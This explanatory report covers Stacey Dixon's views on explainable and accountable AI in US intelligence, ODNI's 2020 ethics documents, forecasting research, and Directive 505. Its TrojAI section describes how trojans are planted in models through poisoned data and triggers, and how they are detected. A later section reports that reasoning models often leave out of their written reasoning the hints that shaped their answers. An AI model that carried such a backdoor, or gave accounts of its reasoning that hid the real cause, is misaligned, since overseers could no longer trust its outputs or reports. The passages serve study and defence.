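# Stacey Dixon on responsible and ethical AI use in US intelligence

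## Dixon's posts and the 2020 AI ethics documents

Stacey Dixon is an American mechanical engineer who worked in US intelligence and its oversight from 2003 to 2025. From August 2021 to January 2025 she was principal deputy director of national intelligence, the second-ranking official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). ODNI coordinates the Intelligence Community, the 18 US government organizations that collect and analyze intelligence. In July 2020, a year before Dixon joined its leadership, ODNI published two short documents on the ethical use of artificial intelligence: a list of six principles, and a framework of questions for staff who buy, build or use AI systems.

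Dixon has made only a few remarks on AI ethics, in interviews, testimony and speeches over several years. The two documents are a useful standard of comparison because they cover the same topics (explainable systems, human judgment, civil liberties and bias) in far more detail. They are not evidence of her personal views, since ODNI issued them for the whole Intelligence Community while she worked at another agency.

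### From engineering to ODNI

Dixon came to AI through research management. Her 2000 doctorate from Georgia Tech was on the mechanics of coronary arteries, and her first intelligence job was on a satellite program. According to the dates in her curriculum vitae, she held posts from 2013 to January 2016 in the research arm of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery and maps. She then became deputy director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the part of ODNI that funds high-risk research, and was its director from September 2018 to July 2019. The fields she lists for IARPA include forecasting, quantum technology, and two that rely heavily on machine learning, biometrics and the translation of human languages. She chose and funded this research rather than doing it herself; her answers to the Senate Intelligence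 Committee's *Questionnaire for Completion by Presidential Nominees* (2021) describe the work as funding researchers to solve "enduring hard technical problems". In July 2019 she returned to NGA as deputy director and stayed until she moved to ODNI in August 2021.

Dixon's job at ODNI involved technology from the start. Before her confirmation hearing on 20 July 2021, she wrote in her answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Additional Pre-Hearing Questions for Dr. Stacey Dixon* that Avril Haines, then the director, wanted her to focus on integrating the Intelligence Community's budget and resources, policies, capabilities, collection and technology. She expected ODNI's deputy directors and the heads of its centers, offices and oversight functions to report to her.

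Dixon brought up AI twice in those answers. Asked how she would improve analysis, she wrote that it depended on better "data discovery, tagging, and processing using artificial intelligence and machine learning". Asked about collection, she listed further progress in AI first among four needs, because it would help agencies process large amounts of data. She also wanted agencies to use the newest research sooner, which she thought might require different ways of buying and contracting. Both answers concern speed and volume, and neither attaches an ethical condition to AI. When she turned to privacy, she wrote generally of "ever-improving analytic tools" without mentioning AI. The answers are good evidence of her portfolio but weaker evidence of her convictions, since a nominee speaks partly for the office and several of her replies restate positions that Haines had already given the committee.

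### The six principles

ODNI's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* is about a page long, with a sentence or two for each principle. Its readers are personnel who have to decide whether to develop or use AI, machine learning included, and how. In plain words, the agencies commit themselves to the following:

- Respect the law and act with integrity: they will use AI in ways that respect human dignity, rights and freedoms, and will obey the law as well as their own rules on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.
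- Transparent and accountable: they will tell the public and the officials who receive intelligence how they use AI, as far as security, technology and the rules on releasing information allow, and will make clear who answers for the results.
- Objective and equitable: they will take active steps to find and reduce bias.
- Human-centered development and use: people will apply their own judgment to what a system suggests, above all where an action could take away someone's constitutional rights or interfere with civil liberties.
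- Secure and resilient: they will make systems as reliable, secure and accurate as they can, and hard for an adversary to manipulate.
- Informed by science and technology: they will keep in touch with researchers inside and outside government and borrow the best methods of both the public and the private sector.

The six principles are worded broadly, and the text sometimes covers less than the titles. For example, "equitable" appears only in the title of the third principle, and the sentence beneath it bases the work against bias on the duty to provide objective intelligence. None of the six mentions explainability, meaning how far a person can find out why a system gave a particular answer, and none names a prohibited use of AI. FedScoop's *ODNI issues guiding principles for ethical artificial intelligence* called the principles basic and unsurprising, and reported that ODNI had made them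 consistent with the Defense Department's principles and with others from the private sector.

### The framework, heading by heading

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), a six-page guide with questions under ten headings, provides the detail. ODNI intends technologists, mission staff, lawyers, privacy officers and a system's eventual users to work through the questions together.

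Under the first heading, on purpose, goals and risks, staff write down what they want to achieve, then consider whether they need AI for it or could use a less risky method. They identify who might benefit and who might be harmed. They also choose performance measures, considering how false positives and false negatives would affect the people being analyzed.

Staff next consider legal obligations and policy. They identify the authority, agreement or contract behind each source of data used to train, test or run the system, and the limits that come with it. For example, an agency should use data subject to the Privacy Act only for purposes compatible with the one for which it was collected. Staff also check whether combining datasets could create new legal or classification problems.

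The third heading is human judgment and accountability. The degree of human involvement depends on the assessed risk, because the guide covers both routine office tasks and highly sensitive analysis. Staff decide at what points, "if any", the process requires a human. But if an action could deprive people of constitutional rights or interfere with their civil liberties, staff must explain how they will ensure that an individual human is involved and accountable. They also name the accountable person, confirm that this person knows about the role, and decide what he or she must understand about the system to judge its reliability. Finally, they consider whether the human in charge may introduce confirmation bias.

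Under the fourth heading, bias, ODNI notes that intelligence agencies build some bias into their systems on purpose. They design models and choose data to screen out irrelevant material, focus on foreign targets and limit the use of information about Americans. The aim is therefore to reduce "undesired bias", which ODNI defines as bias that could make analysis less valid or reliable, harm individuals, or affect civil liberties, for example by letting the government interfere without good reason in people's speech, worship, travel or privacy. Undesired bias can enter through the collection or labeling of data, the choice of model, or the training of users. Staff look for it at each of these stages, ask how the system avoids perpetuating historical discrimination, and decide how much bias, if any, they will accept. According to the framework's introduction, agencies should reduce undesired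 bias as far as is practicable without undermining the AI's "efficacy and utility".

The fifth heading, testing, opens with one of the text's few firm requirements, that staff test every system for accuracy before deployment, under conditions that control for foreseeable risks. They set the performance level they need, check for biased outcomes and security threats, and record the methods and results. If an outside company built the system, they consider what the company's assumptions and motives add to the risk, and what they lose if it withholds its methods as proprietary.

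The sixth heading covers versions. Developers retrain and adjust AI systems, so staff keep records that let an auditor tell which version was running at a given moment, which data it used and what it produced. The seventh heading covers documentation of the system's purpose, the uses it is not meant for, its design and its limits. A later team can then judge whether the system suits a new purpose. If staff fully answered the questions under these two headings and the one on testing, they would leave an audit trail, a record of data and steps that someone else could check.

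ODNI covers explainability under the eighth heading, on transparency. It gives the reason that a system can reach the expected result using inappropriate criteria. Staff decide how much explainability the purpose requires and, for a purchased system, how they will obtain it. They label outputs as coming from AI, have someone verify results independently, and prepare an answer for intelligence consumers who ask "How do you know this?" They also record that machines may make different errors from people. ODNI sets no minimum level of explainability, and agencies must use explainable methods only "to the extent practicable".

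Under the ninth heading, periodic review, staff decide how often to check that the system is still accurate, unbiased and explainable, and that its training data still resemble the conditions in which it works. The tenth and last heading is stewardship. Before deployment, staff name the people who will maintain, monitor and eventually retire the system. They also name someone to receive complaints that it no longer meets the ethical framework, and establish whether that person has the authority to limit or stop its use.

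### Authorship and legal force

ODNI published both documents on 23 July 2020, under John Ratcliffe, the director of national intelligence in Donald Trump's first administration. The framework is dated June 2020. ODNI's news release, *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020), noted that the director had recently approved both documents and quoted Ratcliffe, Dean Souleles and Ben Huebner. Souleles was ODNI's chief technology adviser and had founded its AI office, the Augmenting Intelligence through Machines Innovation Hub. Huebner was its civil liberties protection officer.

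Huebner gave the fullest description of the drafting. On a call with reporters that day, he credited the framework to data scientists, attorneys, privacy and civil liberties officers and others from across the Intelligence Community, FedScoop reported. ODNI's *Ethical AI, Essential for the IC* credits much the same groups with both the framework and the principles. Neither account lists names.

Souleles told reporters that the agencies wanted AI because the world produces far more data of interest to foreign intelligence than they could ever hire analysts to read. He said AI needed its own guidance because it gives probabilities, where older software gave a fixed output for a fixed input, and the agencies still have to tell the president why they reached a conclusion and how it might be wrong. According to C4ISRNET's *Intel community releases framework for ethically using artificial intelligence*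 (2020), he considered the problem of bias "not substantially different" from ordinary intelligence work, in which analysts always have to know the weaknesses of their sources. He also expected people to remain central to intelligence reports. In his 2020 example, AI could count the enemy aircraft on a runway but could not explain why there were more than the day before.

On the same call, he said it was "too early to define a long list of dos and don'ts," and Huebner told reporters to expect further versions as the technology matured. Breaking Defense (2020) noted that ODNI had issued nothing comparable to the 80-page annex behind the Defense Department's principles.

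The documents created no new legal obligations. ODNI wrote in the principles that they "do not modify or supersede applicable laws, executive orders, or policies", and offered them as general norms for applying existing rules. The framework describes itself as a guide and "not a checklist", parts of which may not apply in every case. When reporters asked how ODNI would know whether agencies were following the guidance, Huebner pointed to the documentation, which lawyers, inspectors general and privacy officers could consult, C4ISRNET reported. That kind of oversight works only if staff have written the records. Huebner also described a stricter standard for explainability than the documents set. He said an intelligence briefer can never tell a Cabinet member that "that's kind of what the algorithm is telling us".

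ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) later gave the documents more force by making adherence to such guidance a minimum safeguard. The directive was signed on 17 January 2025 and rests partly on a statute for fiscal year 2023. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or SI, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The official index, ODNI's *SI Ethics*, now lists the documents as the "Super Intelligence Ethics Framework" and "Principles of SI Ethics".

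### Dixon's connection to the documents

Dixon talked about explainability on a podcast that the Senate Intelligence Committee questionnaire dates to 15 August 2018, when she was still IARPA's deputy director. This was almost two years before ODNI published the AI ethics documents, so she cannot have been explaining or defending them. She had been at NGA for a year when they were published. A year later, in August 2021, she joined ODNI and helped to run an institution that already had an AI ethics policy.

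Dixon may have seen a draft. Intelligence Community staff wrote the framework, and NGA is part of that community. As NGA's deputy director, she also sat on a Deputies Committee with her counterparts from the other agencies. But no public evidence has surfaced that she contributed to either text. ODNI's release does not name her, and her curriculum vitae, which covers her posts in some detail, does not mention the documents.

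No known statement by Dixon cites either document. She mentioned neither in her written answers to the Senate in 2021, although the questions about analysis, collection and privacy each gave her an opportunity to do so. A web search for her name with the two titles found no statement by her about either, but such a search can easily miss the spoken part of her confirmation hearing or a passing reference in one of the speeches she gave during more than three years as principal deputy director.

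## Explainability in forecasting and AI security research

Dixon's main public remarks on explainability concern tools that forecast cyberattacks and come from a 2018 episode of the podcast *Intelligence Matters*. C4ISRNET dates the episode to 14 August, the day she was announced as IARPA's next director, while her Senate questionnaire dates it to 15 August. She said the Intelligence Community would need algorithms that people trust and understand, and "ones that you can let run" without worrying about them. In C4ISRNET's paraphrase, she thought an audit trail of how a model reached its predictions would raise analysts' trust in it. She called not knowing how a system got its answer "a very uncomfortable place to be in".

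She was also worried about false alarms. If analysts keep chasing attacks that never happen, the tool isn't very good, and eventually "nobody really believes the predictions". A developer therefore has to balance sensitivity against over-prediction. All of these reasons are practical and concern whether analysts will use the tool.

### How the forecasts work

Dixon was probably describing CAUSE (Cyber-attack Automated Unconventional Sensor Environment), an IARPA program that began in 2016. Victims usually detect an attack in its later phases, and IARPA hoped to get warnings earlier, while attackers are still choosing and studying a target. In Federal News Network's *Forecasting cyber attacks not a rainy day goal for Intel community*, Jason Matheny, Dixon's predecessor as director, gave examples of the traces attackers leave: chatter among themselves, web searches made while mapping a network,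 and the black-market prices of tools that exploit unknown software flaws.

One CAUSE team at the University of Southern California turned such traces into daily counts. In *Discovering Signals from Web Sources to Predict Cyber Attacks* (2018), Goyal, Hossain and colleagues counted mentions of 50 security terms, such as "exploits", on Twitter, about 70 blogs and nearly 300 dark and deep web sites. They also counted newly reported software flaws and traffic to ten decoy computers. Two organizations supplied records of real attacks from July 2017 to January 2018. The team shifted each series of counts by up to 30 days to find the delay at which it best matched the attacks, then used the shifted series to forecast the next month's attacks. A warning counted as correct if a real attack of the predicted type occurred within 21 to 39 hours of it, depending on the type.

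The team scored the forecasts by F1, which combines precision (the share of warnings that are right) and recall (the share of attacks that had a warning) into a score out of 100. The best score for each combination of model, organization and attack type ranged from 19 to 65. In two of the twelve combinations, the best forecast used only the organization's past attacks. The other ten scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the team tried 285 outside signals and reported the best ones.

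The same work compared two models that differed in how easily an analyst could understand them. The linear model added up recent attack counts, recent forecasting errors and the outside signal, each multiplied by a fixed weight, so an analyst could work out how much a jump in forum posts added to the next day's forecast. The other model, a neural network, passed the same kinds of inputs through layers of nonlinear steps and had no short list of weights to read. The neural network scored higher in five of the six comparisons, and the two were almost level in the sixth. Following Dixon's preference for understandable algorithms would have meant accepting lower scores in most of these comparisons.

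But an analyst would have had good reason to look inside the model. Goyal and colleagues found that reports of flaws in Red Hat's Linux software improved forecasts for one of two organizations, although both used Microsoft products. This may be a coincidence, or the number of Red Hat reports may rise and fall with hacking in general. An analyst who saw only the forecast could not have known to ask why the Red Hat reports improved it.

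### The reported accuracy

Alongside the interview, C4ISRNET reported that one automated system was "84 percent accurate" at predicting cyberattacks and that another model was 14 percent more effective than other systems. It did not name the papers behind these figures, which make the research sound stronger than it is.

The first matches *Early Warnings of Cyber Threats in Online Discussions*, an IARPA-funded paper by Sapienza, Bessi and colleagues (2018). Their system read the tweets of 69 security experts every hour, discarded all familiar words, and issued a warning when a new word kept appearing next to terms like "botnet". It produced 661 warnings in five months. Five annotators then judged whether each was strongly related to a current or imminent threat, and a majority said yes for about 84% of them. This is a generous measure of precision, because the annotators could search Google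 for what happened afterwards, and a warning could count even if the attack had already taken place. For example, the system flagged a leak of accounts from an adult website the day after newspapers had reported it. Sapienza and colleagues did not measure how many attacks the system missed or compare it with a simpler method. In its most impressive case, the system first warned about Mirai, malware that hijacks cameras and routers, more than six weeks before attackers used it to knock Twitter and Netflix offline in October 2016.

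The 14% figure probably comes from *Time Series Forecasting of Cyber Attack Intensity* (Werner, Yang and McConky, 2017), which describes a system that beat naive forecasts by 14.1%. The system predicted how many attacks of any type a public list would record on a given day, so an organization could not use it to predict whether it would be attacked next.

CAUSE's manager, Robert Rahmer, was more careful than the press. He told Daly (2019), who runs the website Active Cyber, that social media signals showed promise but were weak individually, and he left questions about accuracy for the end of the program. In *Challenges in Forecasting Malicious Events from Incomplete Data*, Tavabi, Abeliuk and colleagues (2020) removed increasing amounts of the malicious email arriving at two organizations, as spam filters do. The forecasts got worse as more was removed, and the neural network lost most of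 its advantage. The attacks an organization most needs to predict are the rare ones that get past its defenses.

### False alarms and the audit trail

The rarity of attacks also makes false alarms troublesome. In a made-up example, a tool examines 10,000 cases, and real attacks follow in 1% of them. The tool catches 90% of those attacks and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other cases.

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
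|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No warning | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 warnings are right, about 15%. A vendor could still truthfully call the tool 95% accurate, because it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 cases correctly. A tool that never gave a warning would be 99% accurate. If the developers made the tool less sensitive, it might catch 70 attacks and give false alarms in 1% of the other cases. Then 70 of its 169 warnings would be right, or 41%, but it would miss 30 attacks instead of 10. This is the balance Dixon was talking about, and the right setting depends on how the harm from a missed attack compares with the time an analyst wastes on a false alarm.

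An audit trail shows the analyst which data set off each of the 585 warnings in the table, how old the data were and which version of the model was running. Without it, the analyst has to investigate each warning from scratch or start ignoring them. If 300 of the false alarms rest on a single old news story that people were sharing again, the analyst can discard them together, leaving 285 warnings, of which 90, nearly a third, are real. The developers can also fix the fault. Sapienza and colleagues' system already did something similar, since each warning came with the new word, the number of mentions, the forum posts and the related terms. The annotators could see that most false alarms were foreign words or overly general terms, which a better dictionary would remove.

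However, an audit trail doesn't help with the ten attacks that produced no warning. And with a complete record of a neural network's inputs, version and output, someone can repeat the calculation but still not know why those inputs led to that output. Dixon asked for both an audit trail and algorithms that people understand, and the audit trail is much easier to provide.

### TrojAI and its companion program

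As IARPA's director, Dixon also addressed the danger that someone might have tampered with a model. In The Cipher Brief's *Seeking the Security Flaws in Booming Technologies*, an interview ahead of a March 2019 conference, she described two new AI security programs. She said that the world was going to depend on these algorithms and that IARPA did not see others in the community investing in research on their weaknesses. IARPA had this problem itself because it was building on an algorithm whose data set it did not own.

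The first program was TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence). A trojan is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model, often by altering its training data. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, so an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal the trojan. At a conference on 16 April 2019, Dixon gave the example of training data that cause a system to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign, according to Federal News Network's *IARPA working on ways to protect AI training data from malicious tampering* (2019).

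The second program was meant to protect the people in the training data. Dixon asked how to make sure no one can take a finished algorithm and "recreate the faces that were in the database." Biometric Update's *IARPA expands research on protecting AI systems from tampering* quoted the question without naming the program, but the question fits SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems), for which IARPA had issued a draft announcement in January. Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* (2019) reported that SAILS targeted two kinds of attack. In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's predictions. In membership inference, the attacker determines whether a particular example, such as one person's photograph, was in the training data.

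TrojAI's research started in 2020, after Dixon had returned to NGA, so its results are evidence about the problem she raised, not about her views. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes two main ways to find a trojan. Weight analysis searches for statistical oddities in the model's internal numbers. It is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backward to reconstruct the trigger, which takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful.

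This program also had trouble with false alarms. Models with no trojan often learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and the detectors mistook some of these for sabotage. They also missed some trojans. Four detectors had perfect scores on a set of language models whose trojans almost always worked when triggered, but their results varied widely on models with less reliable trojans, and the worst was close to guessing. How to remove a trojan without damaging the model, and be sure it is gone, remains unsolved. Reese and colleagues call the traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest language models.

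They also want detectors whose findings a human operator can interpret, which is close to what Dixon asked of forecasting tools. In one experiment, researchers reconstructed triggers from an image model and used generative AI to make them easier to recognize. Survey participants then chose what each picture showed from eight options. 92% correctly identified a clownfish, but only 3% identified an apple, well below the 12.5% expected from guessing. An analyst who saw the apple picture would have evidence that something was wrong with the model but little idea what it was.

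### Testing before buying

In the same Cipher Brief interview, Dixon complained that many organizations sell their products on anecdotes or hindsight, for example by showing that a product would have predicted the Arab Spring. She wanted buyers to find out whether a capability works "before they spend the money", using scientific tests and common data sets to compare products fairly. Her objection to hindsight also applies to some of IARPA's own research, because Sapienza and colleagues' 84% depended partly on annotators who knew what had happened next.

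Common data sets require someone to share data. Dixon said IARPA had asked companies for records of attacks on them and offered to have a third party hold the data, but the companies' leadership and lawyers had blocked the requests. Without the data, IARPA could not run a program or had to end it early. She guessed that the companies feared exposure of their weaknesses more than they feared the attacks.

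TrojAI came close to the kind of testing she wanted. The evaluators published sets of clean and compromised models for researchers to practice on, then ran each team's detector on models the team had never seen. The hidden models proved essential because detectors easily overfitted to the practice set, performing well there and worse elsewhere. A buyer who judged vendors on a public data set alone would have the same problem.

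### Comparison with the framework

ODNI's 2020 framework covered most of this and went further than Dixon had on documentation. The audit trail in her remarks is for the analyst, but ODNI's records are also for auditors and the people who receive the results. Dixon worried that false alarms would make a tool lose its credibility, and ODNI was also concerned about the people being analyzed.

Dixon's wording on explainability was stricter than ODNI's. She said analysts would need algorithms they understand, while ODNI lets staff decide how explainable a system should be and reminds them to check that level against the Intelligence Community's analytic standards. Under ODNI's approach, an agency could choose the neural network over the linear model in the CAUSE research and justify the choice by its accuracy. Dixon might well have accepted this too. She was speaking on a podcast, and she is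 not known to have discussed the trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

They also differ on testing. ODNI asks what minimum information an agency needs before it approves a system, but its mandatory accuracy test does not call for common data sets or comparisons between competing products, which were Dixon's main points. The framework's periodic reviews do address changing conditions, which her reported remarks do not mention. Its security questions also cover threats inside the model itself. Given TrojAI's findings, an agency that uses a large language model would have trouble answering those questions with much confidence.

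### Explanations from language models

The forecasting tools of 2018 produced a number or a warning. A language model can also write out its reasons, which appears to be what Dixon wanted, but those reasons may not be what produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, for example that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer, and examined cases in which the model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. An analyst reading an explanation that omitted the hint would have found a plausible argument with the real cause missing. Newer models have replaced both, and the percentages may be quite different now.

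Researchers can also examine the model's internal numbers directly. Reese and colleagues report a test of a simple statistical measure, called a linear probe, on language models with known trojans. The probe separated cases in which the trojan was active from ordinary ones with an average score of 0.935, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the researchers needed examples of the trigger to build the probe, and the victim of an attack would not have these, so the method is better at confirming a suspicion than at explaining an unexpected answer.

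People in and around the agencies still want AI to explain its reasoning. At a University of Virginia conference in April 2026, Amy McAuliffe, a visiting professor at Notre Dame, said that this ability was crucial to confidence in AI's conclusions and did not yet exist in government or industry, according to NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026). Her claim is fair for large language models but too broad for linear forecasting models, whose weights anyone can read. In DefenseScoop's *Transparency is key as AI gets smarter, experts say* (2025), Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer, emphasized the human role, describing AI as assisting a person who watches everything that happens during the process. That person can only partly follow the process if the AI's written reasoning leaves out factors that affected its conclusion.

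Dixon does not appear to have commented publicly on language models' explanations of themselves, but an agency can still keep the audit trail she asked for when it uses these models. It can save the question, the documents it gave the model, the model's version and the answer, so that an analyst can check each claim against the documents. A briefer who has to say how the agency knows something can then point to those documents instead of relying on the model's account of its own reasoning. This only covers systems the agency runs. Rebecca Hersman of the Centre for the Governance of AI told the Virginia panel that policymakers may turn to their own language models for advice because they are frustrated by how little they can see of the sources and methods behind intelligence conclusions.

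## Human judgment and accountability in imagery and declassification

Dixon described two jobs that people and AI would share. The first was analyzing satellite and aerial images, which she discussed with The Cipher Brief while she was NGA's deputy director. The interview is undated but is probably from late 2019 or early 2020, since the interviewer treats her return to the agency as recent. She expected NGA to automate routine work first and then give algorithms more complex tasks. Analysts would still study the harder trends, where some data are missing and a person needs creativity and the instinct "to look over here". She called the partnership between analysts and their tools critical. She also thought people underestimated the cost. NGA had not collected its images for machine learning, so it had to choose between converting its archive and making sure new images arrived in a usable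 form.

Dixon had taken part in a similar discussion in September 2018, when she was IARPA's director. She and three other panelists all stressed the importance of AI that augments human analysis, according to the National Archives' *IARPA Director, Leading Program Scientists Tout “Human Machine Team”*, which does not quote her.

Her division of labor has a weakness, because analysts can apply their instinct only to what the software passes along. Suppose software counts the ships in every new image of a port, and an analyst reads the counts. If a new type of vessel arrives and the software misses it, the count looks normal and the analyst has no reason to open the image. That instinct may also come from years of routine work. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said in June 2025 that some employees with more than 40 years of service had "a certain intuitive approach", and he wanted them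 to coach the models, as Freedberg (2025) reported for Breaking Defense. It is unclear how new analysts would develop that intuition once software does the routine looking.

### One document, from first pass to release

Dixon also discussed using AI for declassification in April 2022, when she spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Someone from the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the government's classification system, asked how technology could help. According to CSIS's transcript, *A Conversation with Dr. Stacey Dixon, Principal Deputy Director of National Intelligence*, she answered that AI could make a first pass through a document and flag words that might need redacting. Then "the human can go back and actually do the second pass". She was describing a plan, which she thought would save time but would need investment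 and more mature technology.

In an invented example, the software reviews a ten-page CIA report from 1998 on a foreign government's arms talks. It looks for code names, satellite names and phrases like "a source with direct access", and flags 14 passages. It doesn't flag a sentence on page 7 about a deputy minister who left a meeting before the vote, because none of the words are sensitive. But only four people were in the room, and one was the CIA's source. If the agency publishes the sentence, the other three can work out who the source was.

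If the software shows the whole report with 14 highlights, the reviewer might stop at page 7, but probably only if they know who attended the meeting. If it shows only the highlighted passages, the reviewer has no chance of noticing the passage on page 7. Dixon's phrase "second pass" suggests that the reviewer reads the whole report, but she gave no details.

Earlier in the same conversation, she had explained how people declassified intelligence on Russia's plans before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Specialists from ODNI and the agencies that had collected the information worked together, asking how sensitive the information was, whether another source could have provided it, and whether publishing it would reveal how an agency had obtained it. Someone who asked the last question about page 7 would probably catch the problem. The answer is in the CIA's files on its sources, so searching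 the report for suspicious words cannot find it. A current language model might make the connection if it had those files, but the CIA would have good reason not to share them widely.

An agency could say it uses AI with human review whether its reviewers read every page or check only the passages the software highlights, but the choice can change how many sensitive passages get out. Suppose a batch of documents contains 2,000 sensitive passages. Reviewers working without AI catch 97% of them and miss 60. The software flags 95% and misses 100. If reviewers then read every page and catch 80 of those 100, only 20 get out. If they check only the highlights, all 100 get out, which is worse than using no software.

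Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and withhold harmless information. Restoring a harmless passage that the software flagged carries a small personal risk for the reviewer, while leaving it blacked out carries almost no risk. If it stays blacked out, the public loses the information and will probably never learn of the mistake.

### Who answers for the missed secret

The person who reviews a machine's output and can change it may not be the person accountable for the result. The accountable person has to explain a failure, accept the consequences and get the cause fixed. The reviewer in the example may have had no say in which words the software looks for or how many minutes each document gets, and the official who bought the software and accepted a 5% miss rate may never have opened the report.

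Dixon's remarks support human review, but she did not say in either interview who would be accountable if the software failed to flag a secret. The CSIS conversation moved on to climate change, and she did not return to AI. She may have addressed the question in another speech.

ODNI's 2020 framework is more helpful here because it calls for a named accountable person who understands the system. For the declassification software, that person should know how many secrets it misses and which kinds it cannot detect. The framework's stewardship questions matter after the mistake, when an officer who finds page 7 online needs someone with the authority to stop the software before it processes the next batch. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, observed that the framework contains little on stewardship, even though stewardship affects almost every use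 of AI in intelligence.

The framework still leaves a gap because its strictest accountability requirement protects constitutional rights and civil liberties, which would usually not cover the safety of the foreign source put at risk by page 7. The person accountable for the software as a whole also may not be the person accountable for a particular document.

### From guidance to binding policy

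Congress later gave the framework some legal weight through 50 U.S.C. 3334m. The statute, as published on Congress.wiki, requires the director of national intelligence to set AI policies for the Intelligence Community and keep them consistent with the principles and the framework, "or any successor guidance". The policies must cover, among other things, when to retrain or retire a model, how to audit it, and what documentation an outside supplier must provide. Each agency head must designate a chief AI officer. The statute binds the director when writing policy but does not make each of the framework's questions a legal duty for analysts. ODNI can replace the guidance without asking Congress.

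The deadline for the policies was 22 December 2024. Avril Haines signed Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 26 days later, on 17 January 2025. Dixon was at the end of her time as Haines's deputy, but only Haines's signature is on the directive. It divides the work as follows:

| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Chief AI officer of the Intelligence Community | Answers for carrying out the directive, sets common rules on risk, and designates a shared register of AI models |
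| Agency heads | Appoint their own chief AI officers, audit AI systems periodically, and test them for unexpected changes |
| Agencies' chief AI officers | Oversee each system until its removal from use, and run the process for handling bad outputs |
| ODNI's civil liberties and privacy officer | Helps to write guidance that affects privacy, and reports to the director at least once a year |
| Intelligence personnel | Use each system only for its proper purpose, and answer for the decisions they base on it |

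Under the directive, personnel remain "responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions, and outcomes" they derive from AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject its findings. In the declassification example, the reviewer could overrule any of the 14 flags and would probably have to answer for the decision to release the report. But the software did not flag the sentence on page 7, so the reviewer had no finding to reject. That omission fits better under the rule that agencies need a process for "identifying accountability" when AI produces something unexpected or inaccurate. The CIA would need a way to work out who was accountable, but ODNI does not say who that should be. The directive also requires that agencies be able to audit their AI, and an audit trail could at least show whether the software had read page 7.

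Another rule would affect declassification directly. If an AI system could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output normally takes the highest classification of any of those data. If software trained on top secret files copied a harmless report, the copy might therefore be marked top secret. Staff can apply a lower marking if existing classification guidance supports it, so a person would have to make that decision even if the software found every secret.

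Agencies can waive the directive's minimum practices for managing risk, but must report the waiver within three days. Most of the directive does not apply to free public AI tools that agencies use unmodified, lawfully and on the same terms as everyone else.

### Whether the rules still stand

The statute appears to remain in force. PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies, Standards* listed it in the US Code in April 2026. In July Jay Clayton, the nominee for director of national intelligence, answered "Yes" when the Senate Intelligence Committee asked him to commit to full compliance with it. He now holds the post and in October also took charge of the White House's AI portfolio, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

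Directive 505 is less secure. It survived the change of administration in January 2025 with technical amendments that reflected President Trump's orders against diversity programs. ODNI still listed it in July 2026, as did the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, which marks several other directives as withdrawn or rescinded.

But on 5 June 2026 Trump had rescinded the October 2024 national security memorandum "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The directive relies on those documents for its impact assessments and minimum rules on risk, but not for its provisions on accountability, audits and the right to reject AI findings. Trump also told intelligence agencies to update their AI policies and set a deadline of 3 September for a new governance policy covering national security systems.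 ODNI may therefore have revised or replaced the directive since July.

In March, ODNI was already developing a new policy framework and standards meant to speed up AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). If ODNI replaces the 2020 ethics documents, the statute will require consistency with the replacement, whether it is stricter or looser.

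Trump's memorandum holds commanders, directors and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties when they use AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, read this as giving accountability to the people who already have authority. The privacy group EPIC described the memorandum's assurances on rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). An agency head can be held accountable for a failure, but would rarely know enough about one program's settings to prevent it.

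### Machine-made products and AI coworkers

By June 2025 NGA was sending out some intelligence products that nobody there had reviewed. It put a border around them with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Freedberg reported that the label also shows whether a machine analyzed the image, distributed the product or both. Whitworth wanted commanders, the defense secretary and the president to know this so they could judge the risk and ask questions. Directive 505 requires this kind of notice when AI has produced or substantially influenced intelligence data, unless security or operations prevent it.

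This is close to what Dixon expected, at least for basic work. She had talked about algorithms automating simple tasks, and she never said that a person would check every result. The partnership she emphasized continues in the training of the models and in the more dangerous cases. For targeting, warnings and the safety of navigation, Whitworth said, a model may have to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check". The label shows that no one has reviewed the product, but it leaves much of the checking to the reader, who may be a commander with less time and less skill with images than an NGA analyst. Whitworth's reported remarks do not cover who is accountable for a mistake in a labeled product.

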